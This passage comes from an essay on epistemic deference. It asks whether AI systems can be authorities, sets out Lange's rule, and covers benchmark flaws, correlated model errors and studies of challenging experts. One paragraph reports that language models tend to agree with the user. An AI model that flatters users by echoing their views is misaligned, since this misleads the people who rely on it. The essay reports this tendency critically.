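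Lackey's rules would therefore help only if people can pick out the unusual disagreements in which they do know better. Feeling certain is a doubtful guide because, as Hexsel argues following Grundmann, laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and their confidence that an expert is wrong often comes from their own ignorance of the subject. Suppose certainty doubled the layperson's chance of being right in a disagreement, from about 20% to 40%. Her certainty would then be real evidence that she was right, but acting on it five times would still lower her score from 90 to 89.

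A layperson has much better grounds for questioning an expert's judgment when she has information the expert may lack. For example, a patient may remember getting a rash after taking penicillin, and she doesn't need medical training to use that information. She is in a weaker position if she disputes her diagnosis because she has read a persuasive article about reflux, since her doctor has probably seen the argument before and can better tell what is wrong with it.

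## Can an AI system be an authority, and how would a user know?

The dispute over whether an expert's judgment should replace one's own reasons or be weighed alongside them began with human authorities, such as the doctor who blames a patient's cough on reflux. Some philosophers now ask whether an AI system could also be an authority. The arguments for deferring to experts apply to AI only if some AI systems can be authorities, and a user would still have to find out which ones are, and on which questions.

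### Authority without beliefs

An authority is usually defined as someone who knows or understands more than the people who consult them. Knowledge requires belief, and many philosophers deny that AI systems believe anything. Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025) describes three responses that Rico Hauswald considers in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025): deny that language models can be authorities, credit them with beliefs, or revise the definition of authority. Hauswald chooses to revise the definition because people deal with language models much as they deal with experts. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the similarities are the gap in knowledge, the opacity of the source and the way people defer to it.

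On Hauswald's account, a user defers to an AI system when she takes its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to believe what they suggest. The outputs must be reliably related to the truth, but the system does not need to have beliefs or intend to inform anyone.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this is too broad. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so they would count as an authority on it. One reply is that nobody can ask a tree a question. Jäger's definition, which Lange (2025) adopts in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, requires an authority to be able and prepared to help someone reach the truth. But a calculator can answer questions too, and Lack and colleagues observe that people don't usually treat calculators, maps or clocks as authorities in the way they treat doctors.

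Lack and colleagues allow that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task if people understand well enough what it can and cannot do. A person can know where a system works without knowing how, so this need not conflict with Hauswald's idea that opacity makes AI systems resemble experts. Most patients know that an X-ray shows broken bones but not throat infections, though they couldn't explain why.

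Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that accuracy alone doesn't make an AI system an expert. They start from virtue epistemology, which evaluates beliefs by the intellectual abilities and character of the person who forms them. On their account, an expert must understand her subject and show intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* helps explain why this might matter. He argues that experts must be able to advance their discipline, not just inform laypeople. Someone who had memorised every answer in a medical textbook could inform patients well without being able to advance medicine.

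He also wouldn't know what to do if a patient had an illness that wasn't in the book. The best reason for a patient to care whether her source understands anything is that understanding helps with unfamiliar cases, but researchers can test a system on such cases. A system that did well would still not be an expert in Ferrario and colleagues' sense, but a patient would have good reason to believe its diagnosis.

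Ferrario and colleagues are less strict about authority than about expertise. *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics (IBME), reports that they grant AI weak authority in certain contexts. They also argue that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. This view makes sense for a radiologist who works with an image classifier, but it doesn't help a patient alone at home with a chatbot, because she lacks the expertise that the human has to contribute.

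In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) draw a similar distinction while defending the comparison between AI and human experts against the philosopher Boisseau. They say the comparison was meant to prove only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also doubt that we have to choose between calling AI a scientific instrument and calling it an expert.

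Another argument for treating medical AI as a tool rather than an authority is that doctors owe their authority to a scientific method of looking for the causes of disease, whereas medical AI finds statistical patterns. On this view, as long as medicine looks for causes, doctors should treat AI as one of their instruments and let their own judgment override it.

This argument is stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. Suppose hospitals send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so these patients die less often than other pneumonia patients, and a system learns to predict their lower risk. The prediction is accurate, but if a hospital sent these patients home because of it, some would die. But a patient who wants to know whether a shadow on her X-ray is a tumour has good reason to believe whichever source is more often right about such shadows, even if its judgments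 aren't based on what makes tumours grow.

Mizrahi argues that language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility for what they produce, and because they are "bullshit machines", a term philosophers use for sources indifferent to the truth. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) hold that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them.

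Responsibility does not seem necessary for justified belief. We are justified in believing a thermometer's readings, even though it cannot care about the truth or take responsibility for them. Responsibility matters instead because it gives the people behind a source a motive to be careful, and gives anyone who is harmed somebody to complain to, as Air Canada's customer had.

Bell thinks philosophers can make progress without settling what an authority is. He proposes treating an AI system like a human giving testimony, unless a difference between the two affects the question. He also points out that a layperson with a perfect definition of authority still wouldn't know which of two AI systems to believe. That seems right. For someone deciding whether to accept a diagnosis, the important questions are whether the source is much more likely than she is to be right and whether she can tell.

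### Lange's rule

Lange asks what users should do if some AI systems are artificial epistemic authorities, meaning that they fill the role of a human authority because they are demonstrably better placed than their users in some domain. He first considers AI preemptionism, the view that the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons. The track record argument supports this view for AI as it does for human experts, and Lange thinks the view is more appealing for AI. In narrow domains, some systems are more accurate than specialists and never get tired. He adds that they work without social or economic pressure, which is doubtful because their developers face both.

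He nevertheless rejects AI preemptionism, because he thinks three familiar objections to preemptionism are worse for AI than for people.

Authorities overlook things. A user who can't see how a system reached its answer, but knows that it is usually right, may assume it has taken her own reasons into account. Lange thinks people detect a human expert's fallibility more easily than a system's. However, a chatbot's user, unlike a doctor's patient, can reread what she typed. If she never mentioned her penicillin allergy, she has good reason to think the answer ignores it. The danger Lange describes is greater when the system also draws on medical records or earlier conversations that she can't see.

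Another objection is that deference can trap people in a corrupt community. Lange argues that AI systems can shape what people read and believe without users noticing, and that such systems don't hesitate, express self-doubt or reveal their reasoning in ways that might expose a bad human authority. The second claim describes an image classifier better than a chatbot, because chatbots do sometimes express doubt or contradict themselves. A user may notice these signs, but she can't count on them to appear when the answer is wrong.

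The last objection is that a person who replaces her own reasons with an authority's conclusion may be left with no reasons at all. In Lange's example, a doctor accepts a system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case it weighed most heavily, and stops using her own medical reasoning. With a human colleague, she could at least reconstruct how the colleague reached the diagnosis. Chatbots offer reasons on request, but these may not be what produced the answer.

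Lange instead proposes that the user defer to a recognised authority by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference if any of four conditions holds. Suppose a patient photographs a mole with an app that did well in clinical trials, and the app classifies the mole as harmless. The table shows what each condition might mean in her case.

| Lange's condition | Example |
|---|---|
| **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself | The mole is under a toenail, and the trials covered only ordinary skin |
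| **Signs of unreliability:** evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | The app keeps changing its result when she moves the lamp |
| **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A dermatologist thinks the mole looks suspicious |
| **New evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider | The mole has doubled in size since the spring, which one photograph can't show |

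The rule leads to a sensible decision in all four cases, since she should have the mole looked at, but it doesn't settle how much the app's result should still count. Suppose that 2 in 100 moles like hers are melanomas, and that the app classifies 90% of melanomas and 90% of harmless moles correctly. The reassuring result then lowers her chance of melanoma from 2% to about 0.2%. Suppose also that this kind of growth is five times as common in melanomas as in harmless moles, and that the app is no worse at classifying moles that have grown. Growth alone would raise her chance to about 9%, but growth and the app's result together put it at about 1%.

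So if she deferred to the app, she would underestimate her risk by a factor of five, and if she discarded its result, she would overestimate it by a factor of eight. Lange does say that a user with new evidence can ask the system for an updated assessment or weigh her own reasoning against its conclusion. Weighing gives the right answer here, but she would need to know roughly how accurate the app is and how much growth matters, and few patients know either.

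### Can a layperson tell when to stop deferring?

The patient is best placed to notice new evidence because it is about her own life. But she has to realise that growth is relevant, and participants in Bean and colleagues' study may have left out important symptoms.

A patient who has seen a dermatologist can easily notice when that authority conflicts with the app. But she has to decide whether the dermatologist is "comparably reliable", and if she trusts the app, she may never make the appointment.

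She probably can't detect a domain mismatch unless the maker publishes details of the trials in terms she can understand. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* makes the related point that a person's authority is narrower than their expertise, so someone can correctly identify an expert on skin and still not know whether the expert has authority on a particular judgment. General-purpose chatbots make this harder, since they will answer questions about almost anything and nobody has validated them for most of it. Wu had no way of knowing that he had left the app's area of competence, if it had one, when he moved from fertiliser to herbicides.

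Signs of unreliability are the hardest to detect. An unstable result is a clue, but a systematic bias appears only across many cases. A woman who photographs three moles can't tell from the results whether an app misses more melanomas on dark skin than on light skin. Someone else has to test for this bias, publish the results and get them to her.

Lange's rule is therefore better suited to hospitals and regulators than to patients. He accepts that it is demanding and concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would at least have to show sustained accuracy in its domain, undergo continuing checks, and give users a way to tell when a condition for withholding deference applies. Medical imaging systems that have been through rigorous clinical validation come close. Language models have become much more accurate since Lange wrote, but that meets only one of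 his requirements, so his default of deference does not apply to most chatbot answers.

### Is this just preemptionism with exceptions?

Lange presents his rule as a total evidence view, but it looks a lot like Constantin and Grundmann's qualified preemptionism. They also let a layperson keep evidence from outside the expert's field and evidence the expert has probably ignored, and Grundmann lets her appeal to other experts. Preemptionists can also accept signs of unreliability, since these are reasons to doubt that the source is an authority at all.

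The two views should differ when none of the four conditions holds. On a total evidence view, the user's own opinion still counts, so she should normally be more confident in the system's answer when she agrees with it. But Lange just tells the user to defer in this situation, which, taken literally, is preemption.

In a footnote, Lange says that his exceptions include evidence against the claim itself, and contrasts this with Constantin and Grundmann's focus on the source of a person's evidence. The contrast probably makes no real difference to whether a patient may set her own medical argument against a medical system's diagnosis. Lange's four conditions let her do so only if the system plausibly failed to consider the argument, and in that case Constantin and Grundmann would probably agree with him.

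Lange claims that his account has the advantage of keeping specialists in practice, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. That depends on how often exceptions occur. A radiologist who defers to a system all year and overrules it twice won't keep her skills that way. To keep them, she needs to form her own opinion in ordinary cases too. A real total evidence view would encourage this, unlike a default of deference.

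### Status, reliability and Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Lange's rule applies only to systems that the user already recognises as authorities. Worsnip describes a dilemma about recognising human experts. We can call someone an expert because of their public status, such as a professorship, or because of their record of being right. Status is easy to see, but people who have it may be misinformed, biased or dishonest. A record of being right justifies deference, but a layperson usually can't check it. To find out how often a toxicologist has been right, a layperson would need another way of knowing the truth about toxicology, and would then have little need of the toxicologist.

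Some claims become easy to check after the event. Anyone could see whether the astronomer's comet appeared, and Wu could see what had happened to his sesame. But a user who has to wait for the outcome may learn too late, and she may never find out whether advice about a diet or a pension was right.

Worsnip tentatively suggests treating people as experts if they have the status of experts and we have no strong reason to think them unreliable. This works fairly well for doctors, whose status comes with training and a specialty, but badly for chatbots, whose status is mainly fame. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* mentions research by Kapania and colleagues in which users in India often treated AI judgments as correct and safe whatever the stakes, so the label "AI" may be enough to confer status. By Worsnip's standard, a famous chatbot might count as an expert on everything until a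 user found strong evidence that it wasn't.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who has to choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence she can use:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- whether other experts agree
- what third parties think of the experts, including the credentials they have awarded
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

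Bell argues that agreement, bias and track record matter for AI systems as they do for people, because they bear on whether a source is likely to be right. This argument does not establish how well each of them works for AI.

A layperson can learn very little about an AI system from its arguments. Jones and colleagues found that people who get no feedback may be persuaded about as much by false arguments as by true ones. *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a Cambridge dissertation, identifies the same difficulty with human experts. If a physician explained a cancer treatment in enough detail to prove that it was right, the patient probably wouldn't know enough to recognise the proof.

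**Interests and biases** are sometimes easier to discover. A user may be able to find out whether airlines pay an assistant's developer for bookings. She is less likely to find out what the developer left out of the training data, an omission Bell treats as the AI counterpart of an expert's bias. Language models also tend to agree with the user. This bias can differ with each user, and it is hard to notice because agreement makes her feel that she is right.

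Credentials mean less for a model than for a person, even when both have passed the same exam. A medical licence shows that its holder has passed exams, treated patients under supervision, and not yet done anything bad enough to lose the licence. The exam is a good test of people partly because those who pass can usually do things it doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient is getting worse. We can't assume this of a language model that passes. A regulator's approval of a system for a specific use is much better evidence than an exam result, if it covers the use the patient has in mind.

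### Benchmarks as track records

An AI system's closest equivalent to a track record is its score on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. These scores are in one respect better than any record we have for people, because researchers can put 14,000 questions to each language model under identical conditions, which nobody can do with every doctor in a city. They can also test the same model the public uses, at least until the company updates it.

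SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of AI programming ability, shows how benchmark scores can mislead. It contains 500 programming problems and uses automatic tests to decide whether a model's code solves them. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

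A faulty test lowers the score of a model that solved the problem, while a model that has seen the answer gets credit for remembering it. The two faults can combine when a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, because a model that remembers the expected solution then has an advantage over one that works out another. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

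A layperson looking up a score could not have known any of this. To find a faulty test, someone has to recognise that a solution it rejects is correct, which takes the expertise she hoped the score would replace. She has to trust an auditor instead, and OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use because it competes on them. It helps that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also rated the benchmark "flawed" in September, on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

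Even a sound benchmark measures only average accuracy on its own questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the best model it tested answered 90.5% of questions correctly. For someone in Bogotá with a legal problem, this is better evidence than a score on an American bar exam, but it doesn't tell her whether the model would answer her own question correctly. The score also describes a model working alone on questions somebody else wrote clearly. In Bean and colleagues' study, people using the models did worse than the models did alone.

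### When sources share their mistakes

A user who can't judge one source may ask another and see whether they agree. She learns more from their agreement if the sources make their mistakes independently.

Suppose two independent sources are each right on 90 of 100 yes/no questions. They will both be right on 81 questions and both wrong on one, so they agree on 82, and only one of those shared answers, about 1%, is wrong. If the second source is a copy of the first, they agree on all 100 and are wrong on 10. The table shows two cases in between.

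| Of the 10 questions the first source gets wrong, the second also gets wrong | Questions on which they agree | Shared answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 82 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 90 | 5.6% |
| 8 | 96 | 8.3% |
| 10 (copies) | 100 | 10% |

Agreement between sources becomes weak evidence well before the sources are identical. If two sources are each wrong on 10% of questions and share half their mistakes, their agreement reduces the user's risk of error by less than half. Disagreement is still useful. The two sources disagree on 10 questions in 100, and each is wrong on half of those, so a user who gets two different answers has good reason to check the question properly.

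The same reasoning applies to people. As Worsnip reports, Goldman observed that an expert who merely repeats another's opinion adds no weight to it. Lackey replied that experts rarely just repeat each other, since they check some of each other's work and decide what to pass on. A patient whose two doctors agree usually has at least a little more evidence than a patient with one doctor.

AI models from different companies may share much of their training text, even when their designs differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared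 with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company shared more of their wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A user who consulted both would have wrongly thought she was getting a second opinion.

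Some of this agreement has other explanations. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so both people and models choose them more often. And if the answer key is wrong, two good models will be marked wrong for giving the same right answer, which could explain part of the link with accuracy. Kim and colleagues also measure how often wrong answers coincide, but the table above is based on how often two models fail on the same question.

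In the study of Colombian law, when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which is worse than the best single model. Fifteen models that were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors would produce a correct majority on more than 99% of questions. At least one of the 15 models in the study was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is little help to a user who can't tell which one.

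*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by the square root of (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. At the average correlation of 0.77, averaging the three models' forecasts would therefore reduce the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent.

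The paper gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which would make the reduction roughly 27% to 37%. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research. Surprising events also make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, so the choice of questions affects the result.

The models Kim and colleagues tested and the three forecasting models are no longer current, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But there is little reason to expect their remaining mistakes to be more independent, because the more accurate models in Kim and colleagues' data shared more of their wrong answers.

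A user who wants a second opinion should therefore look for a source that gets its information differently. If Wu had shown the spraying plan to another chatbot, it might have approved the same herbicide based on the same web pages. The label on the container or an agricultural technician would have been a better check, as long as the technician didn't ask a chatbot.

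## Does encouraging people to challenge experts lead to better judgments?

Encouraging people to challenge experts often gets more of them to speak up, but it is harder to show that this leads to better decisions. Airlines and hospitals have trained junior staff to object, and clinics have encouraged patients to ask questions, because people who doubt an expert's judgment often keep quiet. A patient who remembers getting a rash from penicillin, for example, can prevent a bad prescription only if she tells her doctor. But people who know little about a subject can end up worse informed when they check experts' claims for themselves.

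People can challenge an expert and still believe what the expert says. The patient with the cough can accept that she probably has reflux and still ask her doctor what makes a cold unlikely. The arguments for deference are about what she should believe, and they don't imply that she should stay silent.

### Why disagreement might help

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for challenging accepted opinions. He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain some truth that the accepted opinion leaves out. Even a completely false opinion is worth hearing, because people who never have to defend a true belief forget the reasons for it. Mill thought we are entitled to rely on a belief only if others have been free to try to refute it. He also complained that everyone knows they are fallible but few take any precautions against it (quoted in Christensen,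 *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, 2014).

Mill's argument gives people who defer to experts a reason to welcome dissent. A layperson can't test a medical consensus herself, but she has more reason to believe it if competent rivals have tried to overturn it and failed. But the argument works only if good reasons tend to win in the end. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* warns that free debate is itself fallible, and that it may be too much to expect every citizen to sort good information from bad.

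The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, gave a more exact argument for independent judgment. If the members of a group judge a yes/no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. Eleven people who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 75% of the time, and 101 such people do so about 98% of the time. But if five of the eleven copy a sixth, those six always form the majority, and the group is right only 60% of the time.

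Condorcet's theorem also implies that when people are usually wrong, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong. If each of the 101 is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Even when people are usually right, it takes about 40 independent people who are each right 60% of the time to match one expert who is right 90% of the time. The theorem is therefore a poor argument for letting a patient's relatives vote on her diagnosis, but a better one for asking several doctors to write down their opinions before they hear each other's.

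Mill and Condorcet describe benefits to a group, but Worsnip points out that these don't automatically give an individual a reason to stop deferring. That person's own evidence may still favour the expert, and one person's deference hardly affects public debate. Worsnip also describes a possible vicious circle in which people who always defer never develop the skills to judge for themselves. Asking an expert for reasons is a partial remedy, because people can do this and learn from the answer without first deciding that the expert is wrong.

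### Refusing an order

The best-known evidence that one person's challenge makes others bolder comes from experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told a volunteer to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever the man made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, and the man was an actor who protested more as the voltage rose. *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) reports that 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

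In another version, the volunteer sat beside two people who posed as fellow volunteers but worked for Milgram. One refused to continue after 150 volts and the other after 210. Only 4 of 40 volunteers went on to the end. Two companions who obeyed without complaint made much less difference, with 29 of 40 volunteers going on to the end.

The companions who refused probably didn't tell the volunteers anything new about the man's suffering. Many volunteers who obeyed when alone said they had wanted to stop, and seeing others refuse seems to have helped people act on such doubts. Volunteers didn't always recognise this influence. Of the 36 who defied the experimenter with the companions present, 27 said they would have stopped anyway. But only 14 of 40 stopped when alone, so about half of those 27 were probably mistaken.

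A single refusal may not be enough. In a replication Jerry Burger published in 2009, volunteers saw one person refuse, and *Milgram's "Obedience to Authority" Replicates* quotes his conclusion that this "had no apparent effect on obedience levels". Burger's experiment differed from Milgram's in other ways, so we can't be sure that the second refusal explains Milgram's result.

In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 of Milgram's variations, with 740 participants, and found eight factors that influenced obedience, including pressure from peers to disobey. Only one variation included such pressure, so the pooled finding about it still depends on the same 40 men. In another variation, two experimenters gave conflicting orders, and 4 of 20 volunteers continued to the end. Haslam and colleagues also mention archival research that found troubling discrepancies between Milgram's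 public accounts and what he did.

Milgram's results are evidence about what helps people act on an objection, but they don't measure how often people who object to an expert are right. His volunteers had a good reason to refuse, regardless of how much the experimenter knew about memory.

In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues studied a more ordinary disagreement. A stranger who claimed to be a doctor telephoned nurses on duty and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. The drug was a harmless fake, and a member of the research team stopped the nurses before they could give it. Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to obey. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, when the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses, 31 said they would refuse.

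Simply Psychology reports that about half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Encouraging the others to challenge doctors would not have helped, because they hadn't noticed the overdose and so had no doubt to express. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if nurses didn't carry them out.

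In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the test, but they used Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and the name of a doctor they knew, and they let the nurses talk to colleagues. Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision notes, reports that only 2 of 18 nurses obeyed. This result doesn't show whether knowing the drug or being able to ask a colleague made more difference, but both help explain why an experienced ward nurse might refuse an order that an isolated nurse with an unfamiliar drug would follow.

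### Training juniors to object

Airlines began training crews to speak up after accidents in which junior crew members had doubts but did not press them. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off while a Pan Am jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear. The captain answered emphatically that it was, and the engineer didn't ask again. The collision killed 583 people. The following year, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear problem. The plane ran out of fuel, and ten people died. Investigators faulted the captain for neglecting the fuel and the other officers for not making their concern clear enough.

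The training that followed, which United introduced in 1981, is now called crew resource management. It teaches junior crew members to state concerns clearly, and captains to ask for them and take them seriously. It also covers how to divide up work and keep track of what is happening, so it teaches more than how to challenge superiors.

Salas and colleagues reviewed evaluations of this training in 2001 and 2006. Crews generally liked it, and many communicated and worked together better afterwards, but the reviewers could not establish that it had made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that an airline would need many years of flights to detect an effect. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, navigation and collision warnings have also improved. The training has probably prevented some accidents, though nobody knows how many.

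Medicine borrowed the two-challenge rule from aviation. Someone who raises a concern and gets no adequate answer must raise it again. If the second attempt also fails, they must take stronger action, such as calling a supervisor. Under this rule, the flight engineer at Tenerife would have had to ask again. Making persistence part of the job should make it less embarrassing.

The evidence that such training changes behaviour is mixed. In 2009 Pian-Smith and colleagues put 40 trainee anaesthetists through a simulated operation, taught them the rule, and then ran another simulation. The trainees challenged senior doctors more effectively the second time, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. In 2016 Raemer and colleagues included an untrained group in a randomised experiment with 71 qualified anaesthetists. Those who had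 attended a workshop on speaking up were no more likely to speak up in the simulation than those who had not.

These researchers wrote their scenarios to include something worth objecting to. In a real operating theatre, some objections are mistaken, and answering them takes time. To find out whether speaking up improves decisions, a simulation would also need cases in which the senior doctor is right but the trainee has a plausible doubt.

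A 2010 study of American veterans' hospitals by Neily and colleagues comes closer to measuring outcomes. Annual deaths among surgical patients fell by 18% in 74 hospitals whose staff had received team training, compared with 7% in 34 hospitals whose staff had not yet been trained. The training taught staff to challenge each other when they saw a risk, but it also introduced checklists and briefings before operations. The hospitals were not assigned at random. Those with the training started with about 17 deaths per 1,000 procedures and the others with about 15, and both groups ended at about 14, so some of the larger improvement may have been catching up. The result is encouraging for team training as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from staff challenging surgeons.

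### Patients who ask questions

Patients usually know less about medicine than a nurse or a trainee does, but they know more about their own symptoms. A 2007 review by Kinnersley and colleagues covered 33 randomised trials in which more than 8,000 patients received help preparing questions, such as a list of prompts or coaching in the waiting room. Patients asked slightly more questions and were very slightly more satisfied. This is modest evidence that prompting gets people to speak, but it doesn't show that they received better diagnoses.

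Doctors respond to what patients ask for, and this can be good or bad. Kravitz and colleagues tested this effect in 2005 by sending actors on 298 visits to 152 doctors. Some actors described symptoms of major depression. Others described an adjustment disorder, which is milder distress after an upsetting event. There was little evidence that antidepressants help with adjustment disorders. The researchers decided at random whether each actor would ask for medication.

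When actors portrayed patients with depression, doctors prescribed an antidepressant to 31% of those who asked for nothing and 76% of those who asked in general terms whether medicine might help. The higher rate looks like an improvement, since the symptoms warranted treatment. But when actors portraying patients with an adjustment disorder requested a brand they had seen advertised, the share who got an antidepressant rose from 10% to 55%, even though the request gave doctors no medical information that should have changed their minds.

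For someone who can't judge an expert's opinion, a second opinion is a safer way to challenge it, because another expert does the judging. In 2017 Van Such and colleagues examined the records of 286 patients whom primary-care practitioners had referred to the Mayo Clinic for a diagnosis. The final diagnosis matched the original in 12% of cases and was distinctly different in 21%. In the rest, the specialists refined the original diagnosis.

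Practitioners refer the cases that puzzle them, and the study did not independently establish which diagnosis was right, so its results do not show that doctors misdiagnose a fifth of their patients. Still, a patient with a serious illness and an uncertain diagnosis has much to gain from a second opinion, particularly if the second doctor forms a view before reading the first doctor's conclusion.

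### Real and assigned dissenters

If disagreement helps, a committee that agrees too readily might appoint someone to argue the other side. The Catholic Church made this an official role in 1587, when it introduced a "devil's advocate" to argue against candidates for sainthood. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, thinks people assigned to disagree are a poor substitute for people who really do. She describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

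In one experiment, participants sat in groups of four and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favoured a low sum. Each participant then saw messages that appeared to come from the other three members but that the researchers had written in advance. In some groups, all three agreed with the participant. In others, one member argued for a high sum, using the same arguments either as a sincere opinion or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter.

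When participants later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides more evenly than those who had faced a devil's advocate. The latter group produced more thoughts in favour of the position they already held, perhaps using the exercise to reassure themselves.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates. One devil's advocate's real opinion was unknown, another was known to disagree with the position she argued, and the third was known to agree with it. After a group discussion of a management problem, participants who had heard the sincere dissenter proposed more and better solutions than those who had heard any of the devil's advocates. Even the devil's advocate known to believe her own arguments did no better than the other two. Nemeth suggests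 that people respond to the courage it takes to disagree, and that there is little point in trying to persuade someone who is acting a part.

These experiments measured what people thought about and how many good ideas they had. They didn't test whether participants reached the right answer, since neither problem had one. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, used a problem with a right answer, in which groups of three had to choose the best of four job candidates. In most groups, the researchers divided the information so that members could identify the best candidate only by combining what they knew. The table shows how these groups did, depending on which candidates the members had preferred before the discussion.

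| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and at least one was right | 42 | 62% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer. Groups that disagreed discussed 71% of the available information and talked for about 26 minutes, while groups that agreed discussed 54% and talked for 15 minutes. This supports Nemeth's claim that a dissenter can be useful even when she is wrong. But nearly three quarters of the groups in which everyone started out wrong still chose badly, so a dissenter who is right helps much more.

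The task was also ideal for dissent, because the researchers had designed it so that groups whose members agreed were always wrong. In ordinary life, people often agree because the answer is clear. When Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave every member all the information, all 19 groups chose the best candidate. A determined dissenter in such a group would mostly have wasted time.

Assigned dissent may still be better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which devil's advocates improved group decisions, though the improvement may have come from the structure the technique gives a discussion. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* compared devil's advocacy with a method in which someone also defends a counterproposal. Among the 25 groups studied, those with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions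 but took longer to produce a plan.

An organisation can ask for opinions before the most senior person speaks and then call on whoever disagrees, since it can't order people to disagree sincerely. Asking early also preserves some of the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

### Doing your own research

The nurses, co-pilots and committee members in these studies had some relevant training or information. A layperson who doubts an expert often has neither, so she searches online. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments testing whether searching online helps people recognise false news. They chose popular recent articles and had professional fact-checkers rate them. Participants judged whether the articles were true, with or without encouragement to search.

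In every experiment, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. In the first, which had 3,006 American participants, people rated roughly 30% of false articles true without searching, and searching raised that share by 5.7 percentage points. In the second, people judged an article, then searched and judged it again. Among those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true corrected themselves.

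Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, though the effect was not reliable in every experiment. The table shows by how many percentage points searching raised the share of each kind of article that participants rated true.

| Experiment | When people searched | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before judging | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | After a first judgment | +7.1 | +2.1 |
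| 3 | After a first judgment, 3 to 6 months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | After a first judgment, on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Before judging | +10.7 | +15.0 |

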